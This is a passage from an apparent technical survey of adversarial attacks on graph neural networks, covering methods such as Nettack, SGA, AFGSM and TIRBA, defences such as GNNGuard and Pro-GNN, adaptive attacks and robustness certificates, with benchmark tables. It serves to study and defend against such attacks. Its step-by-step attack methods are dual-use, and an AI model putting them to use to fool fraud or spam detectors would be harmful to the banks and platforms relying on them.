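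Zhu, Shan and colleagues then used such traces to detect attacked nodes. They described each node by 17 properties of its position in the graph and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The most useful property alone gave an accuracy of more than 0.75 against Nettack, about 0.9 against Metattack and 0.98 against a gradient attack called GradArgmax. In a bank's network with only a few attacked accounts, a detector that wrongly flagged even a tenth of the honest accounts would raise mostly false alarms.

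### Choosing endpoints by their position

GOttack, which Alom, Ngo, Kantarcioglu and Akcora presented in 2025, describes a node's place in the graph in more detail. It sorts nodes by their orbits, the positions they occupy in small subgraphs. In a path of three nodes, for example, the two ends are interchangeable and share one orbit, while the middle node has another. Two nodes with the same degree can have different orbits. GOttack searches only nodes in selected orbits, then scores the possible edges to them much as Nettack does.

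In the 2026 benchmark, this smaller search cost little on citation graphs. Ngo and colleagues report the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified on CiteSeer and Chameleon after one edge change and retraining:

| Attack | CiteSeer | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 36.4 | 7.9 |
| GOttack | 34.3 | 27.1 |
| FGA | 31.9 | 66.4 |

The gap between GOttack and Nettack was also small on Cora and PubMed, so a node's position appears to be a good guide to which edges are worth scoring. On both heterophilic graphs, GOttack did better than Nettack but far worse than FGA. GOttack's designers are among the benchmark's authors, so an independent test would be useful.

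### Removing suspicious edges before training

The patterns suggest a simple defence, deleting edges between nodes that have little in common. GCN-Jaccard does this before training. For each edge, it calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two nodes, which is the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If two papers have 30 words each and share 10, their similarity is 10/50, or 0.2. GCN-Jaccard deletes every edge with a similarity below a chosen threshold and trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. It can't protect a graph like PolBlogs, whose nodes have no features.

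GCN-SVD uses only the edges. Singular value decomposition splits the adjacency matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value that measures its strength. The strongest patterns capture broad structure, such as large groups of nodes with many links inside them. Nettack's edits mainly affect the weak patterns, so GCN-SVD keeps only the strongest, for example the top ten, and trains a GCN on the matrix they add up to.

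A small example shows why this can suppress a false edge. Suppose a graph has two groups of ten nodes, and every node has an edge to itself and to all the others in its group. An attacker adds one edge between the groups. If we keep only the two strongest patterns, the false edge's entry in the matrix falls from 1 to 0.19, while the entries for genuine edges between nodes in the same group stay within about one per cent of 1.

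The approximation also creates new weak connections. In this example, each end of the false edge gets a link of strength 0.09 to each of the nine other nodes in the opposite group. On a large graph, nearly every pair of nodes can end up with some small value, so the matrix is no longer sparse and takes far more memory. Real graphs are also much less regular than this one, and removing their weak patterns removes some genuine information.

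Jin and colleagues tested both defences against Metattack. The table gives the percentage of all test nodes classified correctly when the attack changed 0, 5 or 25 per cent of the edges.

| Graph | Model | Clean | 5% changed | 25% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 83.1 | 76.7 | 38.4 |
| Cora | GCN-Jaccard | 82.4 | 81.0 | 64.6 |
| Cora | GCN-SVD | 78.0 | 75.7 | 45.9 |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 74.5 | 72.6 | 44.3 |
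| CiteSeer | GCN-Jaccard | 74.8 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| CiteSeer | GCN-SVD | 70.3 | 71.3 | 45.3 |

GCN-Jaccard barely reduced accuracy on the clean graphs, and its accuracy on CiteSeer fell by only about two points under the heaviest attack. GCN-SVD lowered accuracy by four to five points before any attack and brought little benefit. But Metattack made its edits without taking either defence into account.

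### Cleaning the graph during training

Both GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD settle on one cleaned graph before the model has learned anything, so they can't tell whether a deleted edge would have helped the classifier. GNNGuard makes the decision inside the network instead. At each layer it

1. compares the current numerical descriptions of the two nodes at each edge, using their cosine similarity, which is high if the two lists of numbers have similar proportions;
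2. drops edges between nodes that seem unrelated and gives larger weights to edges between similar ones;
3. carries over part of each edge's weight from the previous layer, so that the weights don't change abruptly;
4. combines the neighbours' information using these weights.

An edge can therefore have little weight in one layer and more in the next. A GCN's edge weights, by contrast, don't depend on how similar the linked nodes are.

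Pro-GNN treats the adjacency matrix itself as something to learn. It starts from the possibly altered matrix A and looks for a cleaned matrix S that makes this total small:

classification loss + distance between S and A + sparsity penalty + rank penalty + Σ S[u, v] · ‖xᵤ − xᵥ‖²

Each term has its own weight. The distance term discourages unnecessary changes, and the sparsity penalty discourages extra edges. The rank penalty is the sum of the singular values of S, which favours a few strong patterns, as GCN-SVD does. The last term, where xᵤ and xᵥ are the features of nodes u and v, adds a large penalty for a strong edge between dissimilar nodes. Pro-GNN alternates between improving S and training the network on it, which is slow because of the rank penalty.

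Günnemann points out that methods which filter or reweight edges assume the attacker has added some. If the attacker deletes a genuine edge, the defender has to work out which of a huge number of missing edges to restore. Günnemann also warns that many of the patterns come from Nettack, and that other attacks may leave different ones.

### Testing defences against informed attackers

Mujkanovic and colleagues, in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, tested what happens when the attacker knows about the defence. They surveyed 49 defences and chose seven before running any experiments, mostly the best-cited one in each category. The seven were GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, GNNGuard, Pro-GNN and these three:

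- RGCN represents each node's features as a probability distribution and gives less weight to the more uncertain ones.
- GRAND randomly blanks out features during training and rewards the model for giving consistent predictions across the altered copies.
- Soft-Median-GDC replaces the usual weighted average of the neighbours with a softened median, which a few extreme neighbours can't shift as far.

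They left out adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked graphs. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) later wrote that it had not yet stood out as an effective defence against edge changes, and tried to remove its limitations.

For the single-target tests, Mujkanovic and colleagues used Cora-ML and CiteSeer, with five data splits per graph. For each split, they drew 120 targets, 20 from each of six degree groups. Targets in the lowest group had one edge, and those in the highest had 15 to 25. The attacker knew the defence and its trained weights, and could make up to twice as many changes as the target had edges. For each budget, they recorded how many targets were still correctly classified after the strongest attack they had found. Each defence's robustness score was the area under the resulting curve.

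The comparison was an attack by Nettack on an ordinary GCN, whose edits they copied to the defended model. This is close to how researchers usually test defences. The adaptive attacks started from the same kinds of method but took the defence into account:

- Against GCN-Jaccard, an attacker can consider only edges between nodes similar enough to pass the filter. A first working attack took about half an hour to develop.
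- GCN-SVD took three days. Nettack wastes much of its budget on edges that the approximation removes, so Mujkanovic and colleagues gave each possible edge a weight for how well it would survive. These weights can be added to Nettack's score.
- Pro-GNN's slow training was an obstacle for the attacker too. They dropped the rank penalty while searching for edits, which did not weaken the attack, and restored it for the final test. They also spread the search over several models trained from different random starts, because edits found on one often failed on another.

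The adaptive attacks lowered the robustness scores by 40 per cent on average, across single-target and global attacks and both evasion and poisoning. The drop was statistically significant in 85 per cent of cases. Under global attacks, almost half the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN, and most of the others made little difference. Under single-target attacks, most defences gave little or no improvement.

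GCN-SVD failed most severely. In a global evasion attack that changed 5 per cent of Cora-ML's edges, its accuracy fell to 9 per cent, below the roughly 14 per cent expected from guessing at random among seven classes. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, a defence based on robust averaging, kept some advantage in some settings, though less than their designers had reported. GRAND did well on CiteSeer but less well on Cora-ML, so its advantage depends on the graph.

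These failures occurred even though Mujkanovic and colleagues had tuned the defences to resist adaptive attacks without losing accuracy on the clean graph. They did this because many of the defences were fragile with their designers' settings. They tuned the GCN in the same way, which made it a stronger baseline than the untuned GCN in many earlier comparisons.

The edits that worked were also different from Nettack's usual ones. Linking nodes to highly connected ones was especially effective against GCN-SVD, whereas Nettack prefers low-degree neighbours. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. Low degree and dissimilar features are therefore signs of an attack on an undefended GCN, and filtering out edges with those signs changes which edges are worth attacking.

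For single targets, the most effective method was usually a brute-force search that, at each step, tried every possible flip on the defended model and kept the best one. It works like Nettack without the surrogate, and it rarely did worse than Nettack or gradient attacks. Running the full model for every candidate takes a lot of computation, but an attacker with one target and a small graph could do it.

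### Defences in the 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict on defences, because they asked what happens when neither side knows the other's method. They left out attacks designed specifically to defeat a defence. On the homophilic graphs, the defended models were much harder for Nettack to fool:

| Nettack's average misclassification rate | Undefended models | Defended models |
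|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 49.1% | 32.2% |
| Poisoning | 53.6% | 23.6% |

Against defended models, poisoning became less effective than evasion, but Nettack was still the strongest attack in 8 of the 15 poisoning comparisons.

GNNGuard was the best defence on these graphs, followed by GRAND. With one changed edge, GNNGuard misclassified an average of 5.0 per cent of targets in evasion and 5.9 per cent in poisoning, across all seven attacks and three graphs. On Cora, Nettack made a GCN misclassify 33.5 per cent of targets after retraining, compared with 7.5 per cent for GNNGuard. GOttack did slightly better than Nettack against GNNGuard, at 10.3 per cent.

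Simple edits sometimes got past the defences more easily than optimised ones. L1D-RND had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion comparisons and 18 of 45 poisoning comparisons. On PubMed, one L1D-RND edit per target made GNNGuard misclassify 6.5 per cent of targets in evasion, compared with 2.9 per cent for Nettack. L1D-RND doesn't use any information about the defence either, so its success further suggests that some defences are fitted to the edits that particular attacks tend to make.

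GNNGuard's results on Chameleon show that a low attack success rate can be misleading. GNNGuard removed every edge because most connected pages in this graph are dissimilar. The attacks changed only edges, so they all failed on every target. The rate also leaves out the model's many mistakes on the clean graph, because every target is a node that the model classified correctly before the attack. A bank that used GNNGuard on a heterophilic fraud network could therefore get a perfect robustness score from a model that ignored the network's edges.

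A newer defence, RUNG, did best on the heterophilic graphs. Ngo and colleagues say it reduces most attack rates to about 2 per cent, but their detailed results for one changed edge support this only for evasion. After retraining, the rates were 6 to 21 per cent on Squirrel and 7 to 16 per cent on Chameleon.

They did run one attack, PR-BCD, directly against the defended models, and the results differed only marginally from those of the version that used a separate surrogate. This is weak evidence that knowing the defence doesn't help, because running an existing attack on a new model can miss weaknesses that a tailored attack would find. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that gradient attacks often fail on a defended model until the attacker replaces the parts that give unusable gradients and switches off hard filters during the search.

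The benchmark shows how well a defence works against a fraudster who uses standard software and doesn't know how a bank protects its model. A good defence can make a large difference in that case, but the benchmark can't show that the protection would last once the fraudster learned which defence the bank used. The adaptive tests cover that danger, though their attackers also had the model's weights, which few outsiders would have. An attack on a published defence like GCN-Jaccard can be developed in half an hour, so a bank should not rely on keeping its choice of defence secret.

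Mujkanovic and colleagues also released their altered graphs as a quick test for new defences. If a defence fails on any of these graphs, its designers can tell it isn't robust without developing an attack themselves. Passing is only weak evidence that a defence is robust. In their example, GCN-SVD would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs made specifically to attack it.

### What a certificate guarantees

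Unlike a failed attack, a robustness certificate can prove that a prediction is safe. It guarantees that no change to the graph within a specified set will alter a given trained model's prediction for a given node.

The proof depends on the worst-case margin, the smallest lead that the predicted class can have over any other class after an allowed change. If this margin is above zero, no allowed change can alter the prediction. In the five-node example, the attacker's best single flip still left the wrong class 0.333 behind, which certifies the surrogate's prediction against one edge flip at the target. Two flips put the wrong class 0.090 ahead, so the prediction can't be certified for that budget.

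A real graph has too many possible changes to check them all, so researchers calculate a lower bound on the smallest margin, for example by allowing edges to take any value between 0 and 1. This adds many impossible graphs to the real ones, so the smallest margin over all of them can't be higher than the true one. If the bound is above zero, the prediction is safe. If it is below zero, the prediction may still be safe, because the only graphs that change it might be impossible ones.

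Zügner and Günnemann published certificates of this kind for GCNs in 2019, covering changes to features, and in 2020, covering deleted edges. Neither covers added edges, which make up most of the edits in many attacks. Randomised smoothing runs a model on many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes the most common prediction. It works with any model and can cover added edges, but its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability and applies to the most common prediction, not to a single run of the original model.

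Günnemann's 2022 review found certificates only for evasion attacks, so they offered no guarantee when an attacker had changed the graph before training. Few of an ordinary GCN's predictions qualify for a certificate. Some researchers therefore include the lower bound in the training loss, so that training pushes it above zero for more nodes.

A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct. A model that assigns every paper to the same topic would have a certificate for every node. Each certificate also assumes that the attacker can change the graph differently for each node, so adding up certificates can understate how many predictions would stay the same if the attacker had to use one changed graph for all nodes. Collective certificates address this case.

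## Other attacks on a single node

Most other single-target attacks follow Nettack's general method but change one part of it. Some replace its exact scores with gradients, and one replaces its greedy search with a learned strategy. Others search a much smaller part of the graph, or assume the attacker controls one other account or can only create new accounts.

### Scoring edges by gradient

GradArgmax, the gradient attack by Dai and colleagues, takes a trained GCN, the graph and a target node. It calculates in one step how the target's loss would respond to a small change in each edge, then flips the Δ edges with the largest gradients.

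As Li and colleagues point out, the usual version stores only existing edges to save memory, so it has no gradients for absent edges and can only delete edges. If the budget equals the target's degree, it deletes every edge the target has. In the earlier five-node example, a direct attacker could only delete the edge t–a, which makes the correct prediction safer.

Storing the full adjacency matrix lets GradArgmax add edges, but PubMed's matrix has 389 million entries and takes up about 1.5 gigabytes. Li and colleagues tested this version on Cora with as many flips as the target had edges. A GCN still classified 32.6 per cent of targets correctly, compared with 2.4 per cent after Nettack. GradArgmax calculates its gradients only once, so it can't account for how one flip changes the value of the next.

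The fast gradient attack (FGA) recalculates the gradients after every flip and, as Jin and colleagues describe it, picks the pair of nodes with the largest absolute gradient each time. Recalculating makes the attack much stronger. In the 2026 benchmark, FGA finished second to Nettack on homophilic graphs but far ahead of it on heterophilic ones. However, it still estimates the effect of each flip from the gradient at the edge's current value, which can be misleading.

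Wu and colleagues proposed a correction in 2019 based on integrated gradients. The attacker moves the edge's value from 0 to 1 in small steps and averages the slope of the loss over those steps. If nothing else changes, this average approaches the exact change in the loss as the steps get smaller.

Three steps are enough to show the effect for the edge t–b in the five-node graph. The slopes are 0.95, 0.51 and 0.28 at one-sixth, one-half and five-sixths of the way from 0 to 1. Their average is 0.58, which predicts a loss of −0.343 after the flip. This is close to the exact loss of −0.333, whereas the slope at the starting point predicted +0.389.

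The same attacker could get the exact answer by adding the edge and running the model once. Averaging saves computation only if one set of gradients is used to score many edges at once, but then all those edges change along the path, so the scores are approximate again.

Jin and colleagues say that integrated gradients have a higher success rate than ordinary gradients. But when Mafi and colleagues tested attacks that change features, integrated gradients took 154 seconds per target on Cora, even with only three steps. With five changed features, the method fooled a GCN on 13.0 per cent of targets. Nettack fooled it on 19.5 per cent and took less than half a second per target.

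### Learning a strategy from the victim's answers

All these methods need a model whose gradients the attacker can calculate. Dai and colleagues designed RL-S2V for attackers without such a model. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent changes the graph one edge at a time and receives a reward if the victim model misclassifies the target after the last change. Over many attempts, the agent learns to estimate which edits lead to a reward.

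The number of possible edits is a problem even on a small graph such as CiteSeer, whose 2,110 nodes form more than 2.2 million pairs. RL-S2V's agent therefore chooses the two ends of each edge separately, so it never has to compare more than 2,110 options at once. It compares them using a neural network that summarises each node and its surroundings as a list of numbers.

The agent can reuse what it has learned on new targets, whereas Nettack starts a new search for each one, but training the agent requires many queries to the victim model. Its results on node classification were also modest. Finkelshtein and co-workers, whose own attack appears below, say it lowered accuracy by at most 10 per cent, which they attribute to the restriction to deleting edges.

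### Searching only the target's surroundings

Li and colleagues wanted a faster attack that would work on large graphs. A two-layer model's prediction for the target depends almost entirely on nodes within two steps, so their attack, SGA, leaves out nearly everything else. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear GCN on the clean graph, and find the wrong class with the highest score for the target.
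2. Extract the subgraph of nodes within two steps of the target.
3. Look through the nodes of that wrong class elsewhere in the graph, and keep only the Δ nodes whose possible edges to the target have the largest gradients.
4. Calculate gradients for the edges in the subgraph and the possible edges to the nodes from step 3. Flip the edge with the strongest gradient in a usable direction, which means adding an absent edge if its gradient is positive or deleting an existing one if it is negative.
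5. If the flip added an edge, bring the new neighbour's own neighbours into the subgraph where they are now within two steps. Repeat step 4 until the budget runs out.

For a CiteSeer paper with 13 nodes within two hops and a budget of three, the subgraph starts with at most 16 nodes instead of 2,110. Step 5 ensures that the subgraph gives the same prediction as the whole graph.

The drawback is that step 3 commits the attack to one wrong class and discards most candidates early. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows every node's class, whereas Nettack doesn't need the test nodes' labels. An attacker using SGA could substitute the surrogate's predictions for the missing labels.

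They compared the attacks on PubMed, retraining a GCN after each attack. On the clean graph, the GCN classified 86.5 per cent of the targets correctly. The memory column covers only the stored graph or subgraph, and the times exclude training the surrogate.

| Attack | Time per target, direct | Time per target, influencer | Memory, direct | GCN correct after direct attack | GCN correct after influencer attack |
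|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradArgmax, full matrix | 13.9 s | 14.4 s | 1,483 MB | 15.8% | 77.8% |
| Nettack | 39.5 s | 120.8 s | 769 KB | 3.4% | 72.0% |
| SGA | 0.020 s | 0.021 s | 4 KB | 2.0% | 70.7% |

SGA was 1,976 times as fast as Nettack in the direct attack and 5,753 times as fast in the influencer attack, with slightly better results. Its smaller search explains only part of this speedup. Li and colleagues derive a theoretical speedup for direct attacks of about N/(d² + d), where N is the number of nodes and d the average degree. For CiteSeer the formula gives 134, close to the measured 120. For PubMed it gives about 800, compared with the measured 1,976, and the remaining factor of 2.5 probably comes from how the two programs were written.

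The formula also shows that SGA loses its advantage in a dense graph, where the two-step neighbourhood is no longer small. On Reddit's discussion graph, which has 232,965 nodes with about 100 edges each, SGA took 12 seconds per target, while Nettack and GradArgmax could not finish. After SGA's attack, the GCN classified 5.4 per cent of the targets correctly, but the budget allowed about 100 flips for a typical node.

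SGA also lacks Nettack's degree test. On PubMed, its direct attacks changed degree assortativity by 0.18 per cent on average, slightly more than Nettack's 0.13 per cent.

SGA divides the surrogate's scores by five before applying softmax, which should make little difference. Li and colleagues added this step because they found that the surrogate was often so confident that gradients vanished. But their loss is the gap between two log-probabilities, which equals the gap between the two scores, so dividing the scores by five shrinks every gradient by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. The step can help only if the computer has rounded a probability to 0 or 1.

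### Attacking through one other node

An influencer attack with Nettack usually works through several nodes. In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) asked how much damage an attacker could do by controlling just one node other than the target. On a social network, for example, someone might write a post that changes how a model classifies another user.

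The attack changes the attacker node's features after the model has been trained. If the features are zeros and ones, it flips the one with the largest gradient, recalculates the gradients, and repeats for up to 20 rounds or until the model changes its prediction. Where these features represent words, it changes fewer words than an average node contains. If the features are continuous, it changes several at a time and limits how much each may change. The attacker needs the model's gradients or a good imitation of the model.

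Finkelshtein and colleagues attacked each test node separately and chose the attacker node in different ways. The table shows the percentage of test nodes that a GCN classified correctly under attack. The Twitter graph links users, and the task is to identify those who post hateful content.

| Node whose features change | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 89.1 |
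| Random node within reach | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 | 85.5 |
| Random node within reach, not a neighbour | 76.5 | 61.2 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Node with the largest gradient | 64.4 | 37.5 | 68.5 | 53.9 |
| Neighbour with the fewest edges | 61.2 | 34.5 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| The target itself | 53.4 | 23.4 | 46.3 | 80.1 |

A randomly chosen attacker node does limited damage except on CiteSeer. Choosing the neighbour with the fewest edges works much better, and the attacker can make that choice without the model. This also works better than choosing by gradient on all three citation graphs, because a GCN gives low-degree neighbours more weight. On Twitter, changing a well-chosen neighbour did far more damage than changing the target itself, although the results there varied widely between runs.

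Defences against changed edges gave little protection. One model replaced the average of the neighbours with a more robust average, and was about as accurate as the GCN on clean Cora. Under attack through a random node, its accuracy fell to 48.8 per cent, compared with 71.5 per cent for the GCN.

Finkelshtein and colleagues also let the attacker flip one edge instead of changing features. With a random attacker node, accuracy fell to 70.5 per cent on Cora and 59.7 per cent on PubMed. When the attacker could use gradients to choose any edge in the graph, accuracy fell to 29.7 and 15.3 per cent. Those edges include the target's own, so the second version is no longer an attack through another node.

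They compare these results with the 2018 figures for Nettack's influencer attack, which were 67 per cent on Cora and 62 per cent on CiteSeer. The 2018 tests used different targets and retrained the victim model, so the comparison can't show which attack is stronger.

Attacks that change a node's features also face a practical limit. Many data sets store each text as an average of word vectors, and changing a few of those numbers may produce an average that no real text would have. Finkelshtein and colleagues therefore rebuilt the Twitter features from word frequencies, so that each change corresponded to adding or removing words.

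### Adding new nodes

An attacker often can't edit existing accounts but can open new ones. In a node injection attack, the attacker adds nodes to the graph, chooses their features and links them to existing nodes. The attack doesn't change the original nodes' features or the edges between those nodes.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, developed an early method of this kind, AFGSM. It uses the same linear surrogate as Nettack but adds nodes one at a time and assumes that a new edge doesn't change the degree of an existing node. The target's score for class j after adding a node is then approximately

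old score + ê[v₀] · Σ ê[u] · C[u, j] + ( Σ ê[u] · Â[u, v₀] + ê[v₀]/d̃_new ) · Σ x[i] · W[i, j]

Here v₀ is the target, and C = XW, as before. The value ê[u] is 1/√(d̃_new · d̃ᵤ) if the new node has an edge to u and 0 otherwise, and x[i] is 1 if the new node contains word i. The first added term is what the new node passes on from its neighbours, and the second is the effect of its own words.

The factor in brackets is the same for every word and can't be negative, so whatever the edges are, the useful words are those that count more for the wrong class than for the old one. AFGSM samples as many of these as an average node has words, and never gives the new node two words unless some existing node contains both. With the words fixed and the edge to the target decided in advance, the formula is linear in the other edges. AFGSM ranks these edges by gradient and adds the top ones, up to the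 new node's share of the budget.

Nettack can also attack through injected nodes, but it has to rescore the candidates for every new edge. AFGSM ranks them once per new node, and each score doesn't depend on the size of the target's neighbourhood. Wang and colleagues report that AFGSM was much faster than adapted versions of existing attacks and about as effective.

AFGSM assumes that adding an edge leaves degrees unchanged, on the grounds that the changes are negligible in a large graph. But the error depends on the degree of each node, not the size of the graph. If a node has one edge, a second raises its d̃ from 2 to 3, and AFGSM overstates the new edge's weight by 22 per cent. For a node with 99 edges, the error is only 0.5 per cent. AFGSM therefore rates edges to low-degree nodes too highly.

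*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) describes an attack that needs no surrogate model. Like RL-S2V, it uses reinforcement learning, but its agent designs a new node. The attacker queries the victim model for its class scores and finds the second most probable class for the target. The agent then proposes features for the new node, guided towards the average features of nodes in that class. The agent's reward is the increase in the victim model's loss on its original prediction. A second network makes training more stable by estimating the expected reward, partly from how much the target differs from its neighbours.

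The attack, called TIRBA, was compared with five alternatives, allowing one new node with one edge per target. The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified under three of the alternatives. G²A2C is an earlier reinforcement-learning attack, and PGD follows gradients.

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 31.6 | 21.5 | 23.7 |
| Random | 23.7 | 37.0 | 22.8 | 62.8 |
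| G²A2C | 33.1 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| PGD | 48.0 | 58.6 | 52.4 | 69.2 |
| TIRBA | 63.8 | 74.0 | 58.9 | 88.8 |

These rates include nodes that the GCN misclassified before any attack. On Cora, TIRBA accounts for 44 points of the 63.8 per cent rate. On PubMed, random injection alone brings the rate to 62.8 per cent, and TIRBA's optimisation adds only 26 points.

Lan and Yuan present TIRBA as a way to choose features and edges together, but in this test the new node's only edge always goes to the target, so the agent chooses only features. The results show that it finds good ones. The method also gives each word a value between 0 and 1, and penalizes large totals instead of strictly limiting them. On graphs like Cora, where a paper either contains a word or doesn't, an attacker would still have to turn these values into a real text.

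### Choosing features without a search

If an attacker changes only features, a linear surrogate makes a search almost unnecessary. Mafi and colleagues use this in SepAttack. For a single target t, they derive the best change to the feature matrix under a limit on its total size:

ΔX = √γ · v · wᵀ

The limit is γ. The unit vector v is proportional to each attacker node's influence on t, which is its entry in the target's row of Â². The unit vector w is proportional to the difference between the weights for the wrong class and those for the true class. The formula gives fractional changes. For features that are zeros and ones, SepAttack therefore scores each pair of attacker node and word by multiplying the node's entry in v by the word's entry in w, then makes the γ possible flips with the highest scores.

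They tested it on 40 targets per graph, repeating the experiment with five random seeds. All the attacks changed only features, so the results can't be compared with the success rates of attacks that changed edges. The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified.

| Attack | Time per target, Cora | Cora, 1 flip | Cora, 5 flips | CiteSeer, 1 flip | CiteSeer, 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
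| SepAttack, direct | 5 ms | 13.0 | 23.0 | 8.5 | 19.5 |
| Nettack, direct | 352 ms | 8.0 | 19.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| SepAttack, influencer | 6 ms | 9.5 | 19.0 | 7.5 | 15.5 |
| Nettack, influencer | 407 ms | 6.0 | 16.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Mafi and colleagues report in their text that Nettack takes about 370 milliseconds for the direct attack on Cora, and that the speedup is about 70 times. The gain in success is less impressive. With five flips on Cora, the 3.5-point difference amounts to seven of 200 attacks. On CiteSeer it is 18 of 200.

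Better scoring is also unlikely to explain the gain. SepAttack scores a flip by multiplying the node's influence by the difference in the word's weights, which is the same as Nettack's score Υ. If both attacks used the same weights and aimed for the same wrong class, they would rank the words identically. The gain probably comes from Nettack's feature test, which rules out some of the most damaging words, and from SepAttack's greater access to the model. Mafi and colleagues class SepAttack as white-box but Nettack as gray-box. SepAttack is therefore best understood as a very fast way to make Nettack's feature changes when the attacker knows the model and doesn't need to pass the feature test.

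The derivation doesn't apply to edges, because changing an edge also changes Â². Mafi and colleagues leave that case open. An attacker who can change edges still has to choose among the other methods, and the choice depends mainly on what they can edit and what they know about the victim model. The table compares these methods with Nettack.

| Attack | What it edits | Knowledge of the model | How it chooses edits | Cost |
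|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Edges and features | Surrogate | Exact scores, one change at a time | 39.5 s per PubMed target |
| GradArgmax | Edges, often deletions only | Weights or surrogate | Largest gradients, calculated once | 13.9 s per PubMed target with the full matrix |
| FGA | Edges | Weights or surrogate | Largest gradient, recalculated after each flip | Gradients for all pairs of nodes at each flip |
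| Integrated gradients | Edges and features | Weights or surrogate | Average gradient between 0 and 1 | 154 s per Cora target for features |
| RL-S2V | Edges | Answers to queries | Learned strategy | Many training queries |
| SGA | Edges | Surrogate | Gradients in a small subgraph | 0.02 s per PubMed target |
| Single-node attack | Features or one edge of one other node | Weights or imitation model | Repeated gradient steps | Up to 20 rounds per target for features |
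| AFGSM | New nodes | Surrogate | Approximate formula | One ranking of candidates per new node |
| TIRBA | New nodes | Scores from queries | Learned strategy | Training with repeated queries |
| SepAttack | Features | Weights | Formula, then the highest-scoring flips | 5 ms per Cora target |

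## Why an attack on one node does not extend to many

A spammer who wants a platform to misjudge a thousand accounts could run Nettack on each in turn, but would succeed much less often than Nettack's published success rates suggest. Those rates come from attacking each target separately, on a graph without changes from other attacks. Nettack also ignores side effects that are negligible for one target but add up over many. Still, no theorem rules out attacking many nodes this way, and on a graph as small as Cora, attacking every node would take about an hour.

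### Success rates from separate graphs

In the 2018 tests, Zügner and colleagues attacked 40 target nodes in each of five data splits and made a separate changed graph for each target. On Cora-ML, the retrained GCN misclassified 99 per cent of these targets. This means that it misclassified the target in nearly all of the 200 graphs, not that it misclassified 99 per cent of the nodes in any one graph.

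The 2026 benchmark also attacks each target separately. For each one, Ngo and colleagues start from the original graph, make the changes, retrain the victim model and record whether it misclassifies that target. They discard the changes before attacking the next target, so 50 targets require 50 changed graphs.

Other researchers let the changes accumulate. One collection of attacked graphs, discussed in the GitHub thread *Questions about Netattack*, has a single file for each combination of data set and number of edits per target. Each file contains the edits for many targets, attacked in sequence. According to a reply in the thread, this procedure follows the paper that introduced the defence RGCN, not the original Nettack experiments. It saves storage and training time, but a later attack can undo or reinforce an earlier one, so success rates from accumulated edits are not comparable with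 those from fresh copies of the graph.

Even a test with many targets may cover only a small part of the graph. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced the defence Pro-GNN, used test nodes with more than ten edges as targets. On PubMed, it used only 10 per cent of these nodes, to reduce Nettack's running time.

A short inequality expresses the difference between separate attacks and a global one. Let F(v, G′) be 1 if the model misclassifies node v on the changed graph G′, and 0 if it doesn't. If the same set of changed graphs is open to both attackers, then

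max over G′ of Σ F(v, G′) ≤ Σ ( max over G′ of F(v, G′) )

where both sums run over all target nodes v. On the left, the attacker chooses one graph for all the targets. On the right, the attacker can choose a new graph for each. The two sides are equal only if a single graph fools the model on every target that can be fooled at all.

For the same reason, a defender who certifies each prediction separately and counts the safe ones will underestimate how many predictions withstand a global attack. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) introduced a certificate that assumes the attacker must use the same perturbed graph for all predictions.

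Suppose an attacker can delete 80 words in total, and each prediction is certified against up to seven deletions within two steps of the node. A defender who considers each prediction separately can't guarantee any of them, because the attacker could make all 80 deletions around any one node. But changing a prediction takes at least eight deletions nearby, so if no two nodes' neighbourhoods overlapped, the attacker could change at most ten predictions.

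Real neighbourhoods overlap, so one deletion can count towards attacks on several nodes. Schuchardt and colleagues use linear programming to bound the damage from the worst possible allocation of the attacker's budget. On CiteSeer, this raised the average number of word deletions they could certify against from 7.2 to 351.7. These figures measure what a defender can prove, not how many deletions a real attack would need, but they show how much the assumption of separate graphs can matter.

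The method works much less well for added edges. An attacker who can add any edge can bring any two nodes within two steps of each other, so the defender can no longer rule out distant changes. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) extends the idea to attackers who add new nodes and edges. The exact calculation is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently, so this certificate also relies on an easier approximation.

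### A budget for every node

In the 2018 tests, the attacker could make as many changes as the target had edges, plus two. If we allow this for every paper in Cora-ML, the total is

Σ (dᵥ + 2) = 2 · 7,981 + 2 · 2,810 = 21,582

where dᵥ is the degree of paper v. The number of edges appears twice because each edge counts towards the degrees of two papers. The total is about 2.7 times the number of edges in the graph. Some changes could serve two targets at once, since a false edge between papers on different topics can harm both. Even if every change did so, the total would be 10,791, which is still more than the graph has edges.

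Researchers usually cap the number of edge changes in a global attack at a small share of the existing edges. On Cora-ML, a cap of five per cent allows 399 changes, or one for every seven papers.

This comparison exaggerates the gap because Nettack rarely needs its full budget. In 2018, it needed about three changes on average to make the surrogate misclassify a target. At that rate, 399 changes would be enough for 133 papers, just under 5 per cent of the graph. In the 2026 benchmark, one Nettack edge made a retrained GCN misclassify about a third of Cora targets, so adding one edge for each of 399 targets would also cause roughly 130 errors.

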